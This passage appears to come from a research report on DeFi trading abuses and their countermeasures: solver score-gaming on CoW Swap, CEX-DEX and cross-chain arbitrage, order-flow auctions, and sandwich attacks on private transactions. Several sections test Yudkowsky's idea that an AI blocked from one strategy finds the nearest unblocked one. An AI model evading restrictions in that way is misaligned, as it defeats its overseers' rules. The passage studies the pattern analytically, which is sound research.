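Zhang (2026), in *Incentives and Market Structure in Intent-Based Exchanges*, tracked solvers' daily shares of trading for 395 days around the reform. The Herfindahl index, on which a monopoly scores 10,000, rose from 1,760 to 2,410, and the top solver's share rose from 29.6% to 39.5%. The number of active solvers stayed at about 22. Most of the increase in concentration came from one firm, Rizzolver. Without it, the jump at the reform shrinks from 550 points to 40. Concentration fell for orders under $10,000 and rose most for those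 over $100,000, and this pattern doesn't depend on Rizzolver. Zhang compared only four size groups, which would fall in this order by chance one time in 24, so the pattern is moderate evidence that the reform favored solvers with large holdings.

CoW was still less concentrated than 1inch Fusion, one of its main rivals. *Execution Welfare Across Solver-based DEXes*, with data up to February 2025, puts the share of Fusion's top three solvers at 80%. On CoW, the largest solver at the time, the market maker Wintermute, had 25%.

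### How solvers gamed the score

Solvers commit the best-documented abuses on CoW Swap, and the money often comes from CoW's reward fund instead of from a trader. By the standard of similarity set out earlier, these abuses are very different from the sandwich attacks that batching blocked. But they form a series of their own, in which CoW repeatedly changed a rule and solvers responded.

In July 2022, *CIP-11*, by marco, harisang and colleagues, proposed a ban on inflating the score with fake tokens or sham trades, but cited no case of anyone doing so. One commenter predicted that solvers might deliberately quote optimistic prices to win more auctions, and within weeks CoW's team was describing this behavior.

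In a technique called pennying, solvers reported a slightly better price than they had found and paid the difference themselves if they won. At the time, CoW paid the winner of a one-order batch 85 COW, worth about $10. *"Pennying" as a strategy to win more auctions* (harisang, 2022) gives the example of a solver that finds a pool paying 1,510 USDC for a user's 1 ETH but reports 1,515. If the solver wins, it pays the missing 5 USDC and keeps about $5 of the reward. A few dollars were often enough to change the winner, since the second-best proposal was within $5 of the best in 81% of about 1,000 batches with at least five proposals.

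Users gained from this because they received the inflated price. Honest solvers lost out, and so did the reward fund, which was supposed to pay for better trading algorithms. harisang also worried that a rich solver could keep taking losses until its rivals gave up.

CoW DAO banned pennying that September. Under *CIP-13* (harisang and marco, 2022), CoW's team would investigate a suspected solver, give it a week to stop, and then put slashing to a vote. Thomas Bosman had warned in the forum discussion that a ban would start a race to find other, perhaps more wasteful, ways of losing money to win a batch. He argued that the problem was the reward, which was the same whether a solver beat its rivals by a dollar or by hundreds.

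The DAO largely took this advice in February 2023, when it adopted the reward scheme from *CIP-20* (felixhenneke and harisang, 2023). The winner's payment became the value it delivered minus the second-highest score, within upper and lower caps. If two solvers find the same route, the winner now earns almost nothing, so paying to break the tie loses money.

Solvers found a way to exaggerate under this scheme too. CoW's rules call it overbidding and describe it as the "evolution" of pennying. *How penalties affect bidding of solvers*, a forum post from early 2026, explains the incentive. Suppose that a solver finds a route with $10 of surplus and a 90% chance of going through. If the second-best score is r, the solver gains 10 − r when the trade succeeds and pays a penalty of r when it fails. Its expected profit is

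0.9(10 − r) − 0.1r = 9 − r,

so it should bid $9. A higher bid would win extra auctions only when r is above $9, and the solver would lose money on those.

But CoW has to cap the penalty, or one large failure could ruin a solver. With a $20 cap and $100 of surplus, the break-even bid rises from $90 to almost $98. CoW can't remove the penalty either, because a solver could then promise a price it could deliver only if the market jumped, and let the trade fail at no cost if it didn't. The post reports that, more than three years after the ban on pennying, solvers "overbid regularly" and try to cover the losses with their rewards.

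Overbidding is a close match for Yudkowsky's nearest unblocked strategy. As with pennying, a solver promises more than it expects to deliver and relies on rewards to cover the cost. The match is imperfect because CoW's rules also forbid overbidding. That ban is poorly enforced, since an overbid can look the same as an honest bid that ran into a price change. It's unclear from CoW's accounts whether the solvers that used to penny are the ones now overbidding, and the accounts include no slashing for either practice. The DAO's slashing proposals over the solvers Barter (Anna's *CIP-22*, 2023) and GlueX (put to a vote by CoW DAO in 2024) both followed hacks.

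Solvers also gamed the price quotes that users see before signing an order. From July 2023, CoW paid a flat reward for the winning quote if the order later went through, even if another solver carried it out. *CIP-72* (harisang, felixhenneke and hchone, 2025) reported that many solvers were quoting prices they didn't intend to match. Users then got worse prices than quoted, waited longer or didn't trade at all. On Base, a low-fee rollup, bots traded the same tokens back and forth, and the inflated quotes made many of these pointless orders eligible for rewards. In August 2025 the DAO began to require that a solver also bid at least as much as it had quoted.

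According to its current documentation, *Solver rewards*, CoW Protocol has since gone further and now pays for the five quotes closest to the price at which an order finally trades, so exaggerating a quote reduces a solver's pay. CoW's documents report no new tactic replacing the inflated quotes. The 2-basis-point fee also drove out many of the bots trading back and forth, but CoW Protocol's *CIP-74 Retrospective* reports that total volume fell by more than expected. In February 2026 CoW cut the fee to 0.3 basis points on pairs of tokens whose prices move together, where most of those bots had traded.

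CoW patched another reward without waiting for an exploit. CIP-74 had left small orders barely profitable, so in April 2026 the DAO approved CIP-85, which pays solvers extra for bidding consistently. At first CoW counted the completed orders on which a solver had bid, though CIP-85 acknowledged that solvers could pad this count with bids they never meant to carry out. On June 30, CoW switched to a measure that also depends on how good the bids are and how often the solver settles the orders it wins. There is no published case of a solver padding the count before the switch.

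### Prices below the benchmark

Some solver misconduct cost users money. CIP-11 required solvers to give users at least the price available on major public exchanges. *CIP-52* (Chris, Angelidakis and Henneke, 2024) added a refund procedure after a large order got a poor price and somebody backran it. A solver that falls short has 72 hours to pay the user back before CoW suspends it and puts slashing to a vote. *CIP-52* set no minimum size for a violation, so that solvers couldn't aim just below one.

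Solvers could still shortchange users while beating the benchmark. In early 2025, CoW's team investigated a solver that had been giving surplus from users' trades to CoW AMMs, a type of pool that trades through CoW Protocol. *Recent surplus shifting issues involving CoW AMMs* describes an order on which the user received 29.644 cbBTC, a token that tracks bitcoin. The benchmark, which is based only on simple routes, required 25.97. A slightly more complex route on Uniswap would have paid 29.67, so the user was short by at least 0.026 cbBTC, or about 0.86 ETH at the time.

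CIP-11 had banned such transfers in 2022, and CoW's monitoring had produced alerts, but the team was busy and didn't look into them promptly. The solver repaid some of the users. The new auction of May 2025 was partly a response to this problem. Before it chooses winners, it discards any solution that doesn't share the gains from batching fairly among its orders. This check runs before the trade, so unlike the old ban, it doesn't depend on someone reading an alert afterwards. CoW's later rules and proposals don't describe a successor to this exploit.

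### What users received

Better evidence on users' prices comes from outside CoW. Zhang examined 333,264 trades on CoW and UniswapX and found no detectable change in average prices after CIP-74. The test could reliably detect only changes of about 7 basis points or more, or $7 on a $10,000 trade. CoW's fees rose from about 2 to 5.6 basis points of trading volume over this period, so users could have borne the entire increase without the test detecting it.

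A 2026 post, *Independent look at ENS Endowment execution quality*, checked trades that CoW Protocol handled for the endowment of ENS, a naming service on Ethereum. Large orders in heavily traded tokens, totaling about $39 million, cost an average of 0.53 basis points relative to the public market price in the same minute. That is very low, but the figure covers only one large customer, and the post doesn't test what the same orders would have cost elsewhere.

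One objection to comparisons between services is that each author picks a favorable benchmark. *RediSwap* found that CoW served users better than UniswapX did, but it was promoting a new design meant to compete with both. CoW's own benchmark is also weak. In the cbBTC case it was about 12% below what Uniswap would have paid, so a solver could easily beat it and still pay the user less than Uniswap would. Solvers' quotes are no better as a benchmark for the period when CoW was paying solvers to inflate them.

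## Arbitrage between exchanges and between chains, 2021–2026

Flashbots' auctions and CoW Swap both deal with trades on a single chain. A searcher can also profit by trading in two places, for instance by buying ETH from a pool on Ethereum and selling it on Binance, a large centralized exchange. This cross-domain MEV grew quickly while designers were trying to stop sandwich attacks. If searchers took it up because sandwiching had become harder, that would be displacement, though to a very different strategy.

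### A definition that covers several markets

Obadia, Salles and colleagues (2021), in *Unity is Strength*, gave cross-domain MEV its first formal definition. They call any self-contained system with a shared state a domain, so a blockchain, a rollup and a centralized exchange all count. Suppose that a player can act in domains i and j, and that a sequence of actions a changes the player's balances there by ΔBᵢ(a) and ΔBⱼ(a). If p converts the second domain's currency into the first's, the cross-domain MEV is

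max over a of [ΔBᵢ(a) + p · ΔBⱼ(a)].

An arbitrage between chains is profitable if its trades make a gain in total, even if one of them loses money on its own. During one price gap in 2021, a trader could have sold 238,172 MATIC (the token of the Polygon blockchain) for 116.97 ETH on Ethereum and bought 288,033 MATIC with the same amount of ETH on Polygon. The net gain would have been 49,861 MATIC, or about $112,000. A trader who valued MATIC on Polygon at 10% less, because of the cost of moving it, would still have gained about 21,000 MATIC.

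The definition also implies that block producers on different chains can profit from colluding whenever their joint MEV exceeds the sum of their separate MEVs plus the cost of cooperating. Suppose two pools on two chains price ETH at 20 dollars until a large purchase pushes the price in one of them to 30. A block producer who can trade on only one chain can't profit from the gap, but producers on the two chains can if they act together.

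Flashbots' all-or-nothing bundles protect a searcher on one chain, but nothing similar covers trades that span several chains or exchanges. Obadia and colleagues therefore expected searchers to keep tokens in several places instead of moving them for each trade, and traditional financial firms to have an advantage. Later measurements support both predictions fairly well.

### One trade between Binance and a pool

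CEX-DEX arbitrage exploits the price gap between a centralized exchange and an on-chain one. In this example, the earlier pool of 1,000 ETH and 2,000,000 USDC now charges a 0.3% trading fee. ETH jumps from 2,000 to 2,040 USDC on a centralized exchange that charges 0.1%. The pool still sells ETH at about 2,000 USDC, because its price changes only when somebody trades with it.

The searcher buys from the pool until its price reaches about 2,032, where the fees would eat up the gain from buying any more. Heimbach, Pahari and Schertenleib (2024), in *Non-Atomic Arbitrage in Decentralized Finance*, derive the formula for the best trade, which here is a purchase of 7.87 ETH. The searcher sends this transaction privately to a builder with a payment for a place at the top of the block. Once the block is out, the searcher hedges, meaning that they sell the same amount of ETH on the centralized exchange.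 Leaving out network fees, the accounts might look like this:

| Item | USDC |
|---|---|
| Sale of 7.87 ETH on the centralized exchange, after its fee | 16,034 |
| Purchase from the pool, including its fee | −15,908 |
| Payment to the builder | −100 |
| Searcher's profit | 26 |

If ETH falls by 3.3 USDC before the searcher hedges, the trade makes no profit. Some searchers may sell on the centralized exchange without waiting for the block, but they risk having sold ETH that they fail to buy on-chain.

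The payment to the builder depends on how far prices have moved. On October 16, 2023, ETH moved by more than 0.6% and bitcoin by more than 1.3% on Binance in less than ten seconds. Heimbach and colleagues show that builders' bids for the next Ethereum block began to climb shortly afterwards. The highest bids came from builders with their own searchers doing this kind of arbitrage.

### Estimating the half that nobody can see

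Only the purchase from the pool appears on the blockchain, and it looks much like any other swap. In *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability*, Wu, Sui and colleagues (2025) flagged swaps that reached the builder privately, were the first in their direction in a pool, and exchanged two tokens listed on a major centralized exchange. Other filters removed sandwiches, on-chain arbitrage and ordinary users' trades.

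The researchers then had to guess when each searcher hedged. For every flagged trade, they calculated the return from closing the position at Binance's price at half-second intervals, from one second before the block's scheduled time to ten seconds after it. For 19 of the 23 largest searchers, the median return held steady or rose to a peak and then fell. They took the peak as the moment of the hedge, assuming that the searcher's own trading then moves the price against the searcher. The peak came at 0.5 seconds for a searcher called SCP and at 1.5 seconds for the market maker Wintermute. The other four searchers showed no clear peak, so the researchers excluded them from the revenue estimates.

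By this method, the 19 searchers extracted $233.8 million from 7.2 million trades between August 2023 and March 2025. That is about $32 per trade, or 0.1% of the amount traded. The estimate is an upper bound for these trades because it ignores the cost of moving Binance's price while hedging, but the filters may have missed other trades. The daily count rose 7.2-fold between the third quarter of 2023, when it was between 5,000 and 6,000, and the first quarter of 2025. These counts include the roughly 15% of flagged trades that the researchers later dropped as unprofitable.

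Three searchers took about 73% of the value over the whole period and about 90% by its end. How much a searcher kept depended on its ties to builders:

| Searcher | Builder tie | Revenue | Paid to builders | Median share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wintermute | Same business as rsync | $71.4m | $47.1m | 20.9% |
| SCP | Same business as beaverbuild | $71.1m | $57.4m | 18.5% |
| Kayle (researchers' label) | Probable deal with Titan | $28.3m | $16.0m | 27.9% |
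| Shen (researchers' label) | None | $18.1m | $6.3m | 53.2% |

Independent searchers like Shen paid only what they needed to get into a block. Searchers tied to a builder paid more, which helped that builder win the auction and include their trades. SCP's low margin is a poor measure of what the business earned, since much of the money stayed in-house. Wu and colleagues put the combined profit of SCP and beaverbuild in beaverbuild's blocks at $77.7 million, of which SCP accounted for only $11.1 million. Builders received about 61% of the 19 searchers' total revenue.

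The newest figures are narrower, covering one of Uniswap's largest pools over 17 days in September 2025 (Ladóczki, Rásonyi and Tapolcai, 2026, *Where Does MEV Really Come From?*). CEX-DEX arbitrage made up about $1.97 million of the $6.44 million traded there each day, while sandwiches accounted for about $90,000. The paper's model puts their profits much closer together, at $1,454 a day for arbitrage and $414 for sandwiches, because a sandwich earns far more per dollar traded.

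### Trades between chains

A searcher can also trade between on-chain exchanges on two different chains. Both trades are then public. In *Cross-Chain Arbitrage*, Öz, Mazorra and colleagues (2025) searched nine blockchains for profitable pairs of swaps by the same account or bot in which the second swap reversed the first and the amounts were within 0.5% of each other. They found 242,535 such arbitrages from September 2023 to August 2024, with a volume of $868.6 million and a net profit of $8.65 million. Monthly revenue was roughly a fifteenth of what Wu and colleagues estimate for CEX-DEX arbitrage, though the cross-chain figure is a lower bound and the CEX-DEX figure is an upper bound.

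In 67% of cross-chain arbitrages, the searcher already held the tokens on both chains, and the median time between the two trades was nine seconds. In the rest, the searcher used a bridge, a service that transfers tokens between chains, and the median was 242 seconds. Waiting gives competitors time to close the price gap, but holding tokens is costly if they lose value. Öz and colleagues model the holding cost per unit traded as the token's expected rate of decline divided by the rate at which opportunities arrive. If a token loses 1% a month and the searcher gets ten opportunities a month, the cost is 0.1% of each trade. Frequent opportunities therefore favor traders with plenty of capital. Five addresses made more than half of the trades, and one of them accounted for more than a third of the volume.

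Sandwich attacks between chains are also possible, but the evidence for them comes from simulations. In *Rolling in the Shadows*, Torres, Mamuti and colleagues (2024) searched three rollups, Arbitrum, Optimism and zkSync, for MEV up to August 2023 and found many arbitrages and liquidations but no sandwiches. These rollups hide pending transactions from everyone except the sequencer, so an ordinary searcher can't see a trade in time to sandwich it.

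This protection has a gap when users send a rollup transaction through Ethereum, because the transaction becomes public there before the rollup executes it. The delay was almost always at least two minutes on Arbitrum and typically about one minute on Optimism after a 2023 upgrade. During the delay, an attacker could read the order on Ethereum and buy ahead of it on the rollup. Sending the order to Ethereum through a private channel would not help, since it would still appear in an Ethereum block first.

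Torres and colleagues tried the method on test networks against their own transactions, then simulated it on past data. Of 170,674 potential victims, at most 1,360 would have been profitable to attack, for a total of about $2 million. The rollups had left this very close variant of the sandwich open, but there is no sign that anyone used it. The profits may have been too small, or few people may have noticed the gap. The search for real attacks could also have missed slower ones, because it covered only 100 rollup blocks at a time, about 25 seconds on Arbitrum.

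### Did measures against sandwiching cause the growth?

By the standard of similarity set out at the start, CEX-DEX arbitrage is only a distant substitute for a sandwich. The two strategies also don't compete for the same profit. In the first worked example, the pool's price ended at about 2,081 USDC per ETH without a sandwich and about 2,079 with one, while ETH cost 2,000 elsewhere. The gap left for an arbitrageur is almost the same either way, so preventing the sandwich creates hardly any new arbitrage, and a searcher able to do both could have done both all along.

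None of these studies links the growth of cross-domain arbitrage to measures against sandwiching, and Öz and colleagues point to other causes. On March 13, 2024, Ethereum's Dencun upgrade made rollups much cheaper to use, cutting a typical fee on the rollup Base from $0.50 to $0.003. Average daily cross-chain arbitrage volume rose from $1.56 million before the upgrade to $3.27 million after it. This comparison can't isolate the effect of fees, because trading on Base was also growing fast. Monthly volume on Aerodrome, an exchange there, rose from $229 million in February to $1.39 billion in March. Arbitrage also tended to be higher on days when the prices of ETH and bitcoin swung more, with correlations of 0.42 and 0.32.

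A new token, OMNI, also set off a burst of cross-chain arbitrage after its launch in December 2023. The arbitrage collapsed six days later, when a centralized exchange listed the token. The opening of a new market, rather than a patch, changed what searchers did.

Heimbach and colleagues note that CEX-DEX arbitrage has been possible for as long as on-chain exchanges have existed. They found that it made up more than a quarter of the volume on Ethereum's five largest on-chain exchanges from September 2022 to October 2023, and that it rose with volatility. In their view, the switch from miners to validators made it easier, because searchers could send trades privately to builders and knew in advance who would propose each block. This connects the growth to an earlier countermeasure, since private submission began as a remedy for public bidding wars. But private submission made arbitrage easier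 without making sandwiching harder, so the growth wasn't displacement from sandwiching.

Sandwich attacks also persisted on Ethereum. They were common on average in Mizrach and Yoshida's data, which run to April 2025, although they could have declined during that period.

The main CEX-DEX searchers don't look like converted sandwich bots. They need capital on both sides of the trade, fast price data and cheap access to centralized exchanges, which trading firms already had. On Arbitrum, such traders are also the main buyers of Timeboost, a paid head start. Some sandwich operators may still have switched to CEX-DEX arbitrage. Researchers could check by comparing the accounts and contracts behind the two kinds of trade, but none of these studies reports doing so. On the present evidence, cheaper chains, new markets, volatile prices and private access to builders explain the growth better than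 displacement does.

### What liquidity providers lose

Liquidity providers, who own the tokens in the pool, lose money to CEX-DEX arbitrage. In the example above, they sold 7.87 ETH for 15,908 USDC when it was worth 16,050 USDC elsewhere, losing 142 USDC. Economists call this loss-versus-rebalancing, because it measures how much worse a pool does than an investor who makes the same trades at outside prices. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) treats the CEX-DEX searcher as a classic informed trader, who sees the new price before the other side does.

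A sandwich attacker deliberately worsens the price of the victim's trade, whereas a liquidity provider loses to arbitrageurs because the pool's price is out of date, and would lose as much to an ordinary buyer who arrived first. The pool can catch up with the market only if somebody trades against its old price. Liquidity providers know about this risk in advance and collect fees for taking it. In the pool that Ladóczki and colleagues studied, their model implies that trades other than arbitrage brought in about $8,000 a day in fees, several times the arbitrageurs' profit of $1,454. Pools with more volatile tokens or a smaller volume of ordinary trading could easily do worse.

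One proposed remedy is to produce blocks more often. If outside prices drift smoothly, a shorter wait leaves a smaller price gap to exploit, and the simplest models predict that losses shrink with the square root of the time between blocks. Going from 12 seconds to one would then cut them by about 71%. Ladóczki and colleagues doubt this because much of the profit comes from sudden price jumps. On December 9, 2024, for example, ETH rose from $3,542 to $3,640 on Binance in one second. For the pool they studied, a model without jumps predicted an arbitrage profit of only $48 a day.

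Faster blocks would also make the arbitrage less risky. *Second Thoughts* (Adadurov, Barseghyan and colleagues, 2026) simulated a cautious searcher whose on-chain trades succeed 35% of the time, using prices from July to September 2025. With one-second execution, the searcher made 535% more trades and traded up to 203% more volume. Liquidity providers could still benefit, since many small corrections may cost them less than a few large ones, but the simulation did not measure their losses.

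## Private submission and order-flow auctions on Ethereum, 2021–2026

Unlike arbitrage between exchanges, a sandwich attack needs a victim, and the attacker usually has to know that a particular trade is coming. The simplest defense is to keep the trade out of the public mempool. Flashbots' 2021 auction gave searchers a private route to miners, and from 2022 services such as Flashbots Protect offered ordinary traders something similar. These services then began to auction the right to trade immediately after their users and to return most of the proceeds to those users.

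### From the wallet to the block

A wallet sends each transaction to a server called a remote procedure call (RPC) endpoint, which normally broadcasts it to the public mempool. A private endpoint sends it straight to builders instead. Builders can still read the transaction and could abuse it, but Vinyas and Janicot (2025), in *Private MEV Protection RPCs*, point out that builders need private order flow to win blocks and could lose access to it if they broke a service's rules.

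An order-flow auction adds a stage before the builders:

1. The service shows searchers some details of the pending trade.
2. A searcher who sees a profitable backrun prepares a transaction to go right after the user's, and attaches a bid.
3. The service rejects any bid that involves front-running or sandwiching the user, however high it is, and passes the acceptable ones to builders.
4. The winning builder puts the user's trade, the backrun and a refund into the block. Typically 90% of the bid goes to the user and 10% to the builder.

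The earlier order for 40,000 USDC worth of ETH let a searcher gain 784 USDC from a backrun. If competition pushes the winning bid to 780 USDC, the user gets back 702, the builder receives 78 and the searcher keeps 4. Relative to the outside price, the user then loses 82 USDC, compared with 784 after an ordinary backrun and 1,550 after the sandwich.

Flashbots' *Illuminating Ethereum's Order Flow Landscape*, published in early 2024, describes how a trader sold HAY, an obscure test token, for 2.7 ETH through CoW Swap in October 2023. The winning solver sent the settlement to MEV Blocker, an auction where searchers made 18 bids to backrun it. The block included five backruns, which returned 0.4 ETH to an address CoW Swap had specified.

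### Licensing the neighboring strategy

In Yudkowsky's account, the AI finds the nearest unblocked strategy by itself, whereas here the designers chose to allow backruns, which are similar to sandwich attacks but less harmful. Most of the profit from backruns had been going to validators, but the new auction takes place before searchers compete for a place in the block, so the user is paid first.

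Many searchers took up licensed backrunning. From the spring of 2023 to about the end of the year, 52 of them made 207 ETH from 15,000 arbitrage backruns on MEV Blocker, and 38 made 63 ETH from 2,700 on MEV-Share, the auction behind Flashbots Protect. Their profit margins fell toward zero as competition increased. Flashbots does not report whether any of these searchers had previously run sandwich bots, so the figures do not show whether attackers switched to backrunning.

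An auction that accepts only one kind of bid resembles Yudkowsky's advice to let an AI choose only from approved strategies. But the service can approve only what searchers send through the auction, so it can't stop a searcher from reading the feed and then trading in the same pool through another channel. To prevent that, it has to limit what searchers learn or choose which searchers can take part.

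### What searchers get to see

The main services strike this balance differently:

| Service | Who can read the feed | What the feed contains | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEV-Share | Anyone | Hints that the user selects, such as the pool but not the direction or price limit | Missing details |
| MEV Blocker | Anyone, with a separate stream for selected searchers | Most details of the trade, without the signature or slippage limit, mixed with fake trades | Doubt about which trades are real |
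| Blink | Approved searchers only | The full transaction | Vetting of searchers |

A fourth service, Merkle, worked like Blink and merged with it in 2026.

MEV-Share and MEV Blocker each rely on searchers lacking some information about a trade. A user might send the same trade to both to attract more bids, but a searcher who reads both feeds can combine them, using one for the trade's details and the other to help confirm that the trade is real. In a footnote to its early 2024 article, Flashbots warned that using both services cancels the privacy of each and puts the trade at high risk of a sandwich attack.

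### How much users got back

Vinyas and Janicot compared the services by sending the same 273 transactions through all four between December 6, 2024, and January 16, 2025. Of these, 120 were swaps. The 43 swaps between ETH and USDC produced no backruns at all, because the pools were too large for a modest trade to move the price much. Swaps in less liquid tokens produced some:

| Service | Average value of backruns (ETH) | Average paid to the user (ETH) |
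|---|---|---|
| MEV Blocker | 0.00350 | 0.00350 |
| Blink | 0.00173 | 0 |
| Merkle | 0.00108 | 0 |
| Flashbots Protect | 0.00088 | 0.00088 |

MEV Blocker's average rebate was worth about $12 at the prices of the time. The rebates for Blink and Merkle were zero because both services kept the proceeds of the backruns and paid agreed refunds in dollars to the wallets and apps that supplied the trades. Users who had no such agreement received nothing.

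The ranking is weak evidence. Both researchers worked at CoW DAO, the organization behind MEV Blocker, and only 27 to 30 swaps in each comparison produced a backrun on either service. The differences from MEV Blocker had p-values between 0.04 and 0.09, so they are suggestive at best. The paper's concluding table also gives different averages for two of the services, including 0.0016 ETH for Flashbots Protect. The benchmark does show fairly clearly that most trades earn no rebate.

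Larger samples also suggest that rebates are modest for ordinary users. From July to December 2023, customers of Unibot, a trading service on the messaging app Telegram, received 3.6 ETH from 230 backruns, or about $35 per backrun. CoW Swap's solvers, which handle much larger orders, received 376 ETH from 7,700 backruns between April and December.

### Who switched to private submission

In early 2022, only about 2% of Ethereum's transactions were private. By November 2023, private endpoints carried 41% of the retail trades that Flashbots tracked, and 45% of their value. *Sandwiched and Silent* (Mancino and Rezzoli, 2025) puts the private share of all transactions at 31.8% in November 2024 and 50.1% in February 2025. Nearly all of this increase came in the last month of that period, and gaps in the paper's mempool archive may explain part of it.

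Heimbach and colleagues found in *No Place to Hide* that the share of swaps appearing in the public mempool fell from 60% in mid-2023 to less than 20% in mid-2026. Some of the other swaps occurred during hours with poor mempool data, so the size of the private share is uncertain, but it clearly rose.

One study's result conflicts with the others. Mizrach and Yoshida found just over 98% of finalized transactions in their mempool logs, which cover 2024 and early 2025. Those logs also record when transactions are finalized, so they may include some that never appeared in the public mempool. Otherwise, the figure would be hard to reconcile with the other studies.

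Mancino and Rezzoli also asked whether being attacked makes people switch. They followed 36,205 addresses for 60 days after their first sandwich in the public mempool:

- 37.2% sent at least one private transaction in that time.
- About 7.5% sent no transactions at all.
- Many of the rest were trading again the same day, which suggests that they hadn't noticed the attack or didn't mind the cost.

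Among addresses attacked seven times, the share that adopted private submission within 60 days of the latest attack was 54%.

The researchers interpreted this increase as learning, but they had no comparison group of traders who had never been attacked. Private submission was already spreading, so some victims would have switched regardless. People who suffer seven attacks also trade more than most, which gives them more chances to try a private service. And those who switched had lost about as much as those who didn't, though one might expect the largest losses to produce the most learning. Many victims switched, but the study doesn't show how many did so because of the attacks.

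### Sandwich attacks on private transactions

Moving did not make them completely safe. Heimbach and colleagues searched Ethereum from July 2023 to June 2026 for sandwich attacks on transactions that had never entered the public mempool. (They also found such attacks on Solana, in far larger numbers, and on Tron and Base, but none on Arbitrum or Monad.)

Their method looks for an address that buys a token from a pool and, no more than five blocks later, sells back an amount within 1% of what it bought. Someone else must have bought the same token from the pool between those two trades. No transaction may have two roles, such as victim in one sandwich and front-run in another. A bot must then pass the tests of volume, profit and specialization described at the start.

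To qualify on Ethereum, a bot must also have only private victims in at least 66% of its sandwiches. Without this rule, 31 bots qualify. A threshold of 50% leaves 15, and any threshold from 66% to 80% leaves the same seven. The study therefore counts attacks by specialists and omits private trades caught by bots that work mainly in the public mempool.

The seven specialists carried out 30,607 sandwich attacks and made $622,358 before fees, or about $20 each. Network fees took 59% of this, leaving $254,566. The attacks began in mid-2024, stopped that November, and resumed in August 2025. They peaked in April 2026, averaging 698 a day over one week.

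All seven bots appear to have the same operator. They have similar code, and one usually took over from another within a week. The account that deployed six of them also funded the account that deployed the seventh.

Only 0.25% of the sandwiches were tight. Typically, 58 transactions separated the front-run from the victim and 131 separated the victim from the closing sale, and more than 40% of the attacks spanned two or more blocks. The operator evidently knew that a trade was coming but couldn't control where it would land. This made the attacks riskier, because anyone else who traded in the pool could move the price against the operator. Another trade intervened in 96.2% of the unprofitable attacks but only 22.4% of the profitable ones. Still, 91.9% of the attacks made money before fees, not far below the 98.9% for sandwiches in the public mempool.

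### Where the operator learned of the trades

Builders read private transactions in full, so one of them could have been leaking trades or carrying out the attacks. That builder's blocks should then have contained far more than their share of sandwiches, but no builder showed such an excess. Titan, which built 47.7% of the blocks in the months examined, had 13% to 24% more sandwiches than its share of blocks would predict. Some validators on Solana showed much larger excesses.

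The auctions look more likely. Of the 39,461 victims, 62.7% appeared in at least one of the four auction feeds, and a third appeared in more than one. The largest group, 8,259 victims, appeared only in Blink's data, so approved searchers could read their trades in full. Another 5,280 appeared in both MEV-Share and MEV Blocker but in neither of the other feeds, the combination Flashbots had warned about. In both groups, nearly 90% were the only victim in their sandwich, so few could have been caught in an attack on someone else.

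This evidence is circumstantial, because a trade's presence in a feed doesn't prove that the attacker read it there. We would also need to know how often private trades that nobody attacked appeared in the same feeds. The data are incomplete, so some of the other 37.3% may have passed through an auction unrecorded.

Many of these trades offered searchers little to backrun. A typical backrun buys a token in one pool and sells it in another, while a sandwich needs only one pool, and 68.1% of the victims were trading a pair of tokens that had only one active pool. Heimbach and colleagues simulated the trades whose front-run was in the same block. They ruled out a profitable backrun for 62.1% of these trades and found a direct one worth more than its fees for only 1.5%. If the feeds were the source, they exposed most of these users to attack with little chance of a rebate in return.

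Heimbach and colleagues recommend that auctions withhold trades in tokens with no alternative pool, which would cost users very little in lost rebates. MEV Blocker's documentation describes a similar filter for trades unlikely to attract a backrun.

The feeds in which the victims appeared changed over time:

| When the bot was active | Victims | In MEV-Share | In MEV Blocker | In Blink | In none of the four |
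|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jul–Aug 2024 | 4,214 | 30% | 29% | no data | 67% |
| Aug–Nov 2024 | 13,400 | 30% | 38% | no data | 59% |
| Aug–Sep 2025 | 1,101 | 72% | 59% | 59% | 10% |
| Sep–Oct 2025 | 995 | 67% | 34% | 47% | 11% |
| Oct–Nov 2025 | 1,781 | 53% | 24% | 64% | 14% |
| Nov 2025–Jun 2026 | 17,355 | 30% | 14% | 74% | 19% |
| Apr–Jun 2026 | 615 | 33% | 16% | 58% | 35% |

Heimbach and colleagues take this as a sign that the operator adapted as the auctions changed. The apparent move to Blink between 2024 and 2025 can't support that view, because the Blink data begin only in August 2025. The later rows are more informative, since across the first four bots after that date, the share of victims in MEV Blocker fell from 59% to 14%, while the share in Blink rose from 59% to 74%. The operator may have been looking for better information, or users may have changed services.

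This case has strengths as a test of Yudkowsky's claim. The new attack is very similar to the old one and harms users in the same way, and a single operator kept it up with a series of bots. The information that made it possible probably came from the feeds designed for the harmless alternative. But it's unclear whether this operator had previously attacked public trades, or whether a change to the feeds ended the first campaign in November 2024. The evidence shows that someone found a way around private submission, but doesn't establish that it was an attacker whose earlier method had been blocked.

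### Trades exposed by discarded blocks

Private transactions can also leak by accident. Ethereum occasionally discards a block, usually because it was proposed too late to collect enough votes. By then the block has spread across the network, so anyone can read its private transactions before another block includes them.

Heimbach and colleagues recovered 9,297 discarded blocks from January 2024 to June 2026, containing 56,730 private swaps. Sandwich bots later attacked 2,875 of these swaps, about 5%. The 93 bots included many that normally worked in the public mempool, and their 2,576 attacks are separate from the 30,607 above. The true number is probably higher, since the researchers could recover only two-thirds of the discarded blocks they knew of.

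Until early 2025, nearly all of these victims had also reappeared before the attack in the public mempool, where any bot could find them. After that, some bots began to attack trades that were visible only in the discarded block. These attacks were more profitable because few competitors were looking there. Among the attacks the researchers could price, the median profit after fees was $37, compared with one cent for attacks on trades that had reappeared in the mempool. One bot accounted for 55% of the victims that never reappeared.

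### Why two studies count so differently

Mancino and Rezzoli found 2,932 sandwich attacks on private transactions in November and December 2024, which earned the attackers $293,786 in profit. That profit is almost half of what the specialists in Heimbach and colleagues' study grossed in three years. Heimbach and colleagues found substantially fewer attacks in the same two months.

The newer study attributes the gap partly to outages in Mempool Dumpster, the public archive that both teams used. Mancino and Rezzoli counted a transaction as private if the archive had no record of it, so they counted every public transaction sent during an outage as private. Heimbach and colleagues excluded hours when the archive held less than half the usual number of transactions, then checked the rest against Flashbots' internal records. Gaps in the archive would make Mancino and Rezzoli's count too high,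 although they describe it as a lower bound.

The methods also detect different attacks. Mancino and Rezzoli required both of the attacker's trades to be in one block and from one sender, so they missed sandwiches that span multiple blocks. They also did not exclude bots that mainly attack public trades, which the newer study removes with its 66% rule.

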